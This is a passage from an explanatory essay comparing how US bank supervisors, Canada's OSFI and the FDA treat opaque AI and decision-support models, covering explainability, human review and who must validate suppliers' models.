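A bank that uses a language model to fill in a table and a formula to produce the recommendation is partly within scope. A model's risk depends in part on the quality of its inputs, so anyone validating the formula should also ask how often the language model misreads the accounts. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, similarly argues that auditors already follow data from generative tools through a bank's credit models and into the reserves it holds against bad loans.

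### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC knew that this left a gap. In a spring 2026 report, the agency listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). It also noted that banks might expand their use of generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions".

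On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate such uses, announcing it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order that President Trump issued on 29 September, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order told agencies to use the new name for AI and gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The OCC uses the term for everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with its "promise" and "potential". The term therefore includes even a simple fraud detector and doesn't imply that a system exceeds human ability.

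The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

The same language model could therefore need different controls at different points in the loan case. If it summarises the file, an officer can compare the summary with the original. If it recommends "decline", the bank may want an officer's approval and a record of the model's past results. If it can cancel a £2 million credit line by itself, the bank may also want independent testing, a daily limit on cancellations, and someone with the power to switch it off.

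Opacity is one of many considerations in this scheme. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists explainability alongside factors such as reversibility, financial impact, autonomy and data sensitivity. The framework also states that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, although opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. American lenders must still give refused borrowers specific reasons, and that duty restricts the use of opaque models more firmly than anything the OCC asks its examiners to consider.

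A bank may also consider human oversight when it classifies the risk of an AI use. It could then wrongly rate its loan recommendations as low risk because an officer approves each one, even if the officers seldom catch an error. An examiner could test the rating by asking how many deliberately planted errors the officers had caught.

This framework is not binding either. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Most will probably read it closely anyway, since it contains the questions their examiners may ask. (The OCC discloses that it wrote the framework with the help of AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.)

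The OCC supervises only federally chartered banks. These include the very largest, but state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the state agencies' umbrella group published its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners.

### Canada's Guideline E-23

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's banks and federally regulated insurers. Its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to models of every kind, including AI. When institutions asked how OSFI's expectations for generative models would differ from those for traditional ones, OSFI replied that its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. Each institution rates the risk of each model and matches its controls to the rating.

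OSFI asks for explainability, but the amount depends on the model's purpose, its autonomy, the regulations that apply and its possible effect on customers. An institution decides what it needs when it develops the model. Reviewers independent of the developers then check that the outputs are "appropriately explainable", and the institution reconsiders explainability before putting the model into use. A bank might require no explanation of how a model sorts its incoming email, but insist that somebody can state and check the main reasons for refusing a large loan.

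OSFI says institutions should consider alternative controls for what it calls "black box approaches". An institution can approve a model despite known weaknesses if it compensates for them, for instance by limiting the model's use, monitoring it more closely or holding capital against possible losses. A bank can therefore use a model it cannot explain, but these measures make the model more expensive to use.

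OSFI doesn't define "appropriately explainable", so two banks could set different requirements for the same model and both believe they were complying. This ambiguity results from applying one set of principles to everything from a scorecard to a chatbot. But OSFI does require a bank to decide what explanation it needs before the model is in use, when the bank can still choose a different model.

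### A test of independent review in medicine

American law sets a clearer boundary for medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA regulates medical devices, so software outside the definition can be sold without its review.

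Software must meet four conditions to fall outside the definition. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces. It must work with the kind of medical information clinicians normally use, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the last condition in full.

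Suppose a program recommends a blood thinner for a 76-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. It cites a standard score, which gives him two points for being 75 or over and one for high blood pressure, and a guideline that recommends treatment for men who score two or more. The doctor can check the patient's age and blood pressure, add up the points and read the guideline. A second program processes the patient's whole medical record and returns only "high risk: treat". It may be more accurate, but the doctor can't check how it reached that recommendation.

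The law refers to the basis for a recommendation, not the computation behind it. A language model that gave the same score and guideline might therefore satisfy this condition, even though nobody could follow the steps that led it there. The doctor would then be checking the justification for the recommendation rather than its cause, much as the loan officer can check the interest cover against clause 14. This reading is plausible, but a maker could not be sure of it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects that the FDA's new guidance does not address.

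### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued that guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with the current version on 29 January, according to the document's preamble. The law did not change, but the agency relaxed its interpretation. Previously, software had to offer a list of options to stay outside device regulation. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that the FDA will no longer enforce its device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

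A single recommendation is convenient for doctors, who don't want a padded list of treatments. But a list shows them that there are alternatives, and they may be more likely to accept a single answer without thinking.

The FDA also treats urgency as a reason a clinician may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation. If a nurse has three minutes to respond to an alarm for possible sepsis, it makes little difference whether the alarm comes from a neural network or a formula printed on a card. Even completely readable software can therefore fail the test. This approach fits the evidence on human review better than a rule about the software alone would, but Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

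To help clinicians with their review, the FDA recommends that makers disclose certain facts in the software or its labelling. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, these include the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. These facts describe the product as a whole, so a doctor still needs to know which facts about the individual patient support the advice.

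The test also concerns what the software is meant to make possible, not how clinicians use it. A program could let every doctor review a good basis for its advice, and many might still follow the advice when it was wrong, as clinicians did in the experiment with chest X-rays.

### What happens to software that fails the test

A company can still sell software that fails the test, but it generally has to satisfy the FDA with evidence first. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA divides decision-support software into "non-device" products, which the law exempts, and "device" products, which the agency regulates. The program that returns only "high risk: treat" would count as a device.

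How much evidence a maker must provide depends on the device's risk and on what is already on the market. For the riskiest devices, the maker has to show that the product is safe and effective. For many others, the maker only has to show that the product is as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale, which may not require a clinical trial. Some low-risk devices need no review. The law is therefore structured to require proof that opaque software works, but that proof may be weaker than a patient would expect.

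### Who has to hold the evidence

Banking and medical rules both allow evidence of performance in place of an explanation, but they differ on who must produce that evidence when a supplier built the model.

| Rules | What may stand in for an explanation | Who must hold it for a supplier's model |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Benchmarking, interpretability measures, results and monitoring | The bank, with outside help if it wants |
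| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Alternative controls, such as limits on use and closer monitoring | The bank, even if the supplier withholds its methods |
| US medical software outside device regulation | Nothing: the clinician must be able to review the basis | The maker supplies the basis and the clinician reviews it |
| US medical devices | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, or of equivalence to an existing device | The maker, who submits it to the FDA |

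Each arrangement has a weakness that the other avoids. A maker knows how it built its product and can afford large tests, but its evidence may not apply where people use the product. For example, even if a regulator had approved Epic's figures for its second sepsis model, each hospital would still have needed a local test to choose its threshold.

A bank can test a supplier's model on its own customers, but it may have only 20 relevant files and may not know what is in the supplier's training data. Canadian institutions raised this problem during OSFI's consultation. In the letter that accompanies *Guideline E-23*, OSFI made no exception for models they cannot inspect or for suppliers who refuse to share documents, and left each institution to obtain what it needs. Institutions also asked for a grace period so that they could validate a supplier's update after it had gone live. OSFI declined,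 although it allows them to use a model for limited purposes before validation is complete.

OSFI's position puts pressure on suppliers, since a bank that can't get the documents may have to buy elsewhere. *OSFI New E-23 Model Risk Management Guidelines*, advice to clients from the Canadian law firm Deeth Williams Wall, warns that the changes will affect companies that supply models as well as the institutions that use them.

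It would make sense for an independent assessor to do the general test of a model once, and for each bank to check the model only on its own files. Suppose a supplier sells one credit model to 200 banks, a thorough general test costs £500,000 and a check on one bank's files costs £20,000. If every bank does both, they spend £104 million in total. If they split the work, the total is £4.5 million. These figures are invented, but the saving would be large on almost any assumptions, and 200 banks sharing the cost could afford a much more thorough general test.

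### Critics who want stricter rules

Some critics think American supervisors have given up too much. In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, observes that they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Their objection was stronger then than after the OCC published its framework in November. But the framework adds no requirements, so it gives critics who want binding rules no reason to be satisfied.

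A related set of policies makes it harder for bank examiners to issue criticism and escalate it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has attacked these limits, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI. This seems the more serious complaint, because supervisors can do a lot with vague guidance if they are free to tell a bank that its testing is inadequate, but much less if they have to wait until the practice is plainly unsafe.

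*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners can use existing tools to make sure that AI systems operate safely. Supervisors may also be stricter in private than on paper. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, October 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

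The medical guidance has also loosened. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes it as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without prior review. This does little harm when doctors can check the software's advice. The danger is with products that are described by their makers as reviewable but that busy clinicians will in practice follow without checking, since nobody will have tested them before sale.

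### Critics who find them too heavy

Banks complain most about suppliers. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), several trade groups argue that supervisors' expectations should reflect how little bargaining power banks may have. A small bank can't make a leading AI company hand over its training data, but that doesn't reduce the risk to the bank's customers. The bank can still run its old files through the model and count the errors.

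Canadian institutions made a better version of the argument, suggesting that OSFI should require less information about how a supplier developed its model and more about how the institution reviewed it. OSFI refused to lower its expectations. Its position had some merit, because testing can't easily replace some facts, such as the date when a model's training data ends. But a short list of such facts would be easier to get from suppliers than full documentation, and the bank could make up for much of the rest with extra tests.

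The trade groups and OSFI also disagree about suppliers' suppliers. The bank may buy its loan-review software from a small company whose product runs on a model from OpenAI. If OpenAI changes that model, the software's verdicts may change, even though the bank has no contract with OpenAI. The trade groups want supervisors to make clear that banks needn't directly manage such indirect suppliers. OSFI says that a review of a supplier's model should include any models that feed into it. There is room for both views, because a bank that can't manage OpenAI can still require its own supplier to report any change.

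American Banker's opinion article objects more radically that validating generative tools before use is "nearly impossible" because their behaviour keeps evolving, their inputs shift and staff find new uses for them. It adds that a bank that delays its AI defences may be in more danger than one that deploys them early, because attackers don't wait for validation.

The argument is persuasive for cyber defence but less so for credit. If the bank's contract guarantees a fixed version of the model, the bank can use that version only for renewals and test it on renewals, which removes much of the supposed impossibility. The bank also doesn't have to respond to attacks at machine speed. If validation takes another six months, its officers can keep making the decisions while the bank records what the model would have recommended in each case.
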